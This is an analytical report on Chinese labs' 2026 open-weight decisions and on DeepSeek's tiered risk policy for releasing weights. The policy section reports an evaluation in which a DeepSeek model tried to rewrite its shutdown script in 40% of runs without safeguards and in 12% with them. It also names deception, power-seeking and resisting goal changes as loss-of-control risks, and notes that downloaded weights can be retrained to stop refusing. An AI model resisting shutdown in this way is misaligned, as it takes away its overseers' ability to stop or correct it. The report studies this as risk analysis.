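| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5.3 (14 August 2026) | Apparently | – | – |
| MiniMax | M4 (4 December 2026) | – | – | MiniMax-M2 (October 2025, MIT) |
| Tencent | – | – | – | Hunyuan-A13B (June 2025, Tencent's own licence) |
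| ByteDance | Doubao series | Not as of 2025 | – | Seed-OSS-36B (August 2025, Apache 2.0) |
| Ant Group | – | – | – | Ling-1T (October 2025, MIT) |

Nankezhou's *Quality Check Report on DeepSeek's Output* cites DeepSeek's transparency page for the April date. Alibaba ran a text-prediction test on the base version of V4-Pro, which is good evidence that the V4-Pro weights are public.

Three of the seven labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and apparently Zhipu, have published a flagship's weights in 2026. ByteDance's approach is the closest to Alibaba's. In 2025 it sold its main Doubao models only as a service but published the weights of a 36-billion-parameter model, almost the same size as Alibaba's December release. MiniMax, Tencent and Ant Group have all published the weights of large models before, but their current flagships can't be classified as open or closed.

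Alibaba and Tencent both recently announced that they would reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to lower the risks of open-weight releases, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网). This hints that Tencent may plan to publish the weights of some strong models, since a company that planned to keep them all closed would have less need for the precaution. Alibaba still kept Qwen4-Max closed, so perhaps it had the smaller Qwen4 models in mind, or a later release of Max.

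Tencent publishes the weights of Hunyuan-A13B, but the licence grants no rights in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. A small German company could therefore use Qwen4-35B-A3B freely but would have no licence to use Tencent's model, even though it can download both.

### Moonshot's K3 and its successors

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July, a few days before Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* called K3 the largest and best open-weight model yet. K3 scored 60 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, ahead of Qwen3.8-Max at 58 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8 at 57. It also cost $0.86 per task, compared with $1.13 for Qwen3.8-Max.

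Zhipu launched GLM-5.3, which also scored 60, on 14 August, two days after Alibaba put the Qwen3.8-Max files online. If Zhipu published the weights immediately, Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's first open flagship, fell from second to third among open models within two days. The same article describes Moonshot and Zhipu as trading the lead in open models while Alibaba kept its best models closed.

This may help explain why Alibaba didn't open its flagship again in November. An open flagship attracts the most attention when it is the best one available, and Qwen3.8-Max never ranked first among open models on this index. A developer who wanted a very large open model could choose K3 and get a slightly better score for less money. But Alibaba could also have concluded that it needed to open a stronger model next time.

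By November, Moonshot had two newer models, K3.1 and K3.1 Pro. K3.1 clearly beat Qwen4-Max on Terminal-Bench in Alibaba's launch comparison. If Moonshot has published K3.1's weights, anyone with enough servers can download and run a model that is better at command-line work than Qwen4-Max. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed would then do little to limit what the public can run, though it would still stop other companies from selling it.

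Moonshot may have kept K3.1 Pro closed, since companies often use "Pro" for the version they charge more for. If it has opened K3.1 and closed only the Pro version, it has a split like Alibaba's, but with a much stronger open model. If it has closed both, K3 was its last open flagship, and Moonshot has closed its flagship in the same autumn as Alibaba. A model's name is poor evidence of its licence, and it is unconfirmed whether the weights of either model are open.

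Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition, that very successful commercial products display the model's name prominently. Alibaba probably copied this condition, because its licence for Qwen3.8-Max includes it with the same thresholds for users and revenue. Alibaba also requires large model hosts to get a separate licence, which Moonshot did not require for K2.

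### MiniMax's M4

MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, launched M4 on the day Alibaba released its small Qwen4 model. TechNode's headline describes M4 as a flagship with a million-token context window and support for Chinese-made chips. It is unclear from the headline whether people can download the model, since companies use "launch" for both hosted services and downloadable weights.

The terms of M4 are therefore unconfirmed. MiniMax released M2 under the MIT licence in October 2025, so a closed M4, or one with limits on commercial use, would bring the company closer to Alibaba's position. Missing weights in the first few days would be weak evidence that M4 will stay closed, since Qwen3.8-Max was also closed for its first nine days.

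Support for Chinese chips gives MiniMax some reason to publish its weights. A company that owns such chips but can't send its data to an outside service needs the weights to run the model itself. But MiniMax could license the weights privately to these customers, so chip support alone doesn't imply that it will publish them.

### How DeepSeek's conditions work

DeepSeek's 12-page document summarizes its policy on "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from its models. In the document, DeepSeek restates its commitment to open weights, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model, and let users keep their data on their own machines. It also argues that defenders can adapt open models to their needs, which makes society less dependent on any single system.

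The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) lists behaviours this includes, such as self-replication, deception, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names the same four areas and adds radiological and nuclear risks to the second. DeepSeek may have written the policy partly for European regulators, perhaps because it wants users in Europe.

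In each area, DeepSeek first tests what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that the difference matters because a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to. Finally, DeepSeek assesses whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The answer may differ between a hosted model and a downloadable one, because the company's filters stay on its servers.

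DeepSeek then compares the model with two groups of rivals, the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading models that companies offer only through controlled services. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Main conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary safety assessment |
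| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The analysis must show a safety margin, and the committee must approve |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. 观察者网 reports that there are five across the four areas, each defined by the setting in which someone uses the model, the source of the threat and what the model enables. A chemical weapons line, for example, might concern an untrained person who could make a weapon only with the model's help.

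DeepSeek assigns a tier separately in each area and ignores the model's overall ranking. Suppose it tests a new model and gets these invented scores, where a higher number means more dangerous ability:

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 60 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 40 | 45 | 70 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 75 | 70 | 74 | L3 |
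| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 50 | L1 |

Although the new model is far behind the closed leader in three areas, DeepSeek would still have to show a safety margin for manipulation before publishing the weights, because being harmless in other areas doesn't offset the model's manipulation score. We therefore can't tell from Qwen4-Max's score of 43 on the Intelligence Index which tier it would fall into. We would need its results in each risk area.

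For models in L2, DeepSeek also has to prefer safeguards that still work after release and consider publishing in stages. Filtering the training data might be one such safeguard.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Switching versions could create a difference like the one in Alibaba's August release, when the hosted Qwen3.8-Max had features that the download lacked, though DeepSeek would at least have a stated safety reason for it.

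### Why downloads need a separate test

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek removes the filters that protect its hosted service before testing any model it plans to publish. The unfiltered model is closer to what a user will have after downloading it. Hosted and open releases also need separate approval, so a model can be approved for only one of them.

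A recent evaluation by Concordia AI illustrates the difference. DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, the August version of its flagship, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. In one test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

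On those figures, the safeguards stopped about 70% of the attempts. Anyone who runs the downloaded model would have to build equivalent protection. The 12% is also a reason not to assume that filters make the hosted version safe.

We would need the details of the test to know how worrying this is. Interfering with a shutdown is more serious if the model wasn't told to finish its task no matter what, because a model with that instruction may treat a shutdown script as another obstacle. Concordia isn't fully independent, since DeepSeek hired it and uses red lines that Concordia helped write. But a hired evaluator has little to gain from exaggerating its client's failures, so the unflattering result is fairly credible.

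People who have a model's weights can run it without filters, and they can also retrain it to stop refusing. The published accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe tests without filters but don't mention tests after this kind of retraining. If DeepSeek doesn't run those tests, it will underestimate what a determined attacker can do with the weights.

### A threshold that moves

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other labs have released, so the same model could be in L2 one month and L1 the next. For example, if Moonshot published a model with greater hacking ability, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one without the extra analysis.

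The argument for this is that the weaker model adds little danger, because attackers can already download the stronger one. That is reasonable for a single release but works less well when several labs apply the same rule, because each can point to the last release while the number of dangerous models grows. The weaker model may also be cheaper to run or easier to retrain than the stronger one.

DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to record, in its risk estimates, how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much the release contributes both by itself and cumulatively. Estimating the cumulative contribution could reveal a gradual build-up of risk, if DeepSeek takes it seriously for L1 models too.

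Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed may also have made DeepSeek's review slightly stricter. If Max is better than every open model in one of the four areas, publishing it would have raised the threshold for L2, and DeepSeek could have released its next model more easily.

The other threshold depends on the closed models, and American labs may be slowing down. OpenAI has said that it paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic has moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, as 刘 reports. If DeepSeek keeps its pace while the leading closed models improve more slowly, it will reach L3 sooner. Under its own rule, it would then have reason to move towards Alibaba's arrangement once it caught up.

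### Who checks the decision

DeepSeek has set up an ethics committee to oversee the policy. It has at least seven members, with a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. All the regular members therefore work for the company that benefits from the release, although the safety and legal staff could make it harder for the product team to push a model through.

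The safety margin for an L3 model is in an internal record, so outsiders can't check how large it is, and the policy's summary apparently gives no number for a sufficient margin. DeepSeek does promise a model card with every general-purpose model, including a summary of the test results, with any external evaluations, and the reasons for the release decision. This would be more than Alibaba has given for Qwen4-Max.

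刘 doubts that companies will keep safety promises when these conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek would give up the most by following its conditions for L3 models, which are the most likely to win it customers and attention. Its first L3 model will therefore be a much better test of the policy than the wording. If DeepSeek publishes the weights, the model card should show whether DeepSeek had real evidence of a margin.

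It is also unclear whether the policy is still in force. On 4 December, 观察者网 reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's transparency page. Its report relied on copies saved by social media users and gave no explanation from the company. DeepSeek may have removed the file to correct a mistake or because it is reconsidering the conditions. ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current in an article dated 6 December, and its opening account did not mention the removal. Until DeepSeek restores the document or explains its absence, the conditions are best read as what the company intended on 3 December.

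### What the Chinese government has encouraged

The Chinese government regulates AI services closely, but its official texts have so far been fairly supportive of open models. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for support for open-source AI communities and for projects with international influence. It also encouraged universities to give students credit for open-source work.

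A brief on a Commerce Ministry server, *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次”* (April 2025), had made a similar case. It presented DeepSeek as an example for the world and recommended using the open-source trend to spread AI more widely and equally. Its advice doesn't bind any company. It also cites the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which is too strict for most of the models it seeks to promote.

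China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. The rules clearly cover Alibaba's apps, but it is less clear that they cover a lab that only publishes weights for developers. They therefore leave room for open releases but don't explicitly permit them.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies also signed voluntary AI safety commitments, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). They promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to build internal structures for safety. DeepSeek's tests, model cards and committee closely match these three promises, so its December policy looks more like a late fulfilment of them than a sudden turn against open weights.

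None of these texts requires a lab to publish its weights or sets a capability level above which it must withhold them. Alibaba and DeepSeek both operate under the same official encouragement, so it can't explain why they differ. Stanford HAI warns that state support for open models may not last, and a serious attack using a Chinese open model would give officials an obvious reason to reconsider.

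### Are Chinese labs closing their best models?

People who think Chinese labs are turning away from openness have mostly pointed to Alibaba, as Jordamøn and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* did in the spring. Qwen4-Max and Alibaba's stricter licences for hosts fit this view. After DeepSeek published its policy, many developers feared that the company would also stop releasing weights, 观察者网 reports.

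Baidu, the Chinese search company, also fits this pattern. Stanford HAI cited Baidu as an example of the spread of openness because it dropped its closed strategy and began publishing weights in 2025. But Baidu kept its next flagship, ERNIE 5.0, closed at its introduction that November. Like Alibaba, Baidu has a large cloud business and could sell access to its best model there.

观察者网 and ChinaTechNews disagree with the developers about DeepSeek. They point to its renewed commitment to open weights and treat the conditions as a limit on particular risks. DeepSeek's behaviour supports them so far. On 2 December, the newspaper 第一财经 ran a headline about a rally in shares linked to Huawei's chips after another DeepSeek open-source release. The lab was evidently still publishing the day before its policy came out, though it's unclear from the headline what it had released.

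Those who expect Chinese labs to keep publishing weights have a good commercial argument, which is that many foreign companies won't send confidential files to a server in China. With open weights, they don't have to. A lab that closes its best model loses these customers unless it can persuade them to trust its servers. Chinese open models are clearly already reaching users abroad, since Stanford HAI considers their worldwide spread important enough to need a policy response.

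But users don't necessarily bring revenue. A foreign company that runs the weights on its own machines may pay the lab nothing, and Stanford HAI considers the business models behind open releases uncertain. Publishing Qwen4-35B-A3B while keeping Qwen4-Max closed is one way to address this, but it works abroad only if the free model is good enough to attract developers and the paid one is enough of an improvement that they accept using Alibaba's servers.

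In 2026, Moonshot and DeepSeek have mostly been more open than Alibaba. The argument of Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, would suggest the opposite, because it implies that owning a cloud is the deciding factor. One explanation is that a cloud company has more to lose by publishing its best model, since it already has business customers who might pay for exclusive access. A start-up without such customers may need the publicity of an open flagship more than it fears being undercut by other companies that host the model.

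If that explanation is right, Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek should become more reluctant to publish their best weights as they gain paying customers, whatever their safety policies require. DeepSeek may face some of this pressure soon. In November, 第一财经 reported on 31 investors in a large funding round for the lab, although its founder, Liang Wenfeng, would keep control, according to the headline.

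There is little evidence so far that Chinese labs in general are turning away from open flagships. Three of the seven labs in the table published a flagship's weights this year or appear to have done so. Only ByteDance clearly resembles Alibaba, and the evidence for that is from 2025. But those three flagships date from August or earlier. Confirmed terms for K3.1 Pro and M4 would be much better evidence of what Chinese labs are doing this winter, and either could change the count.
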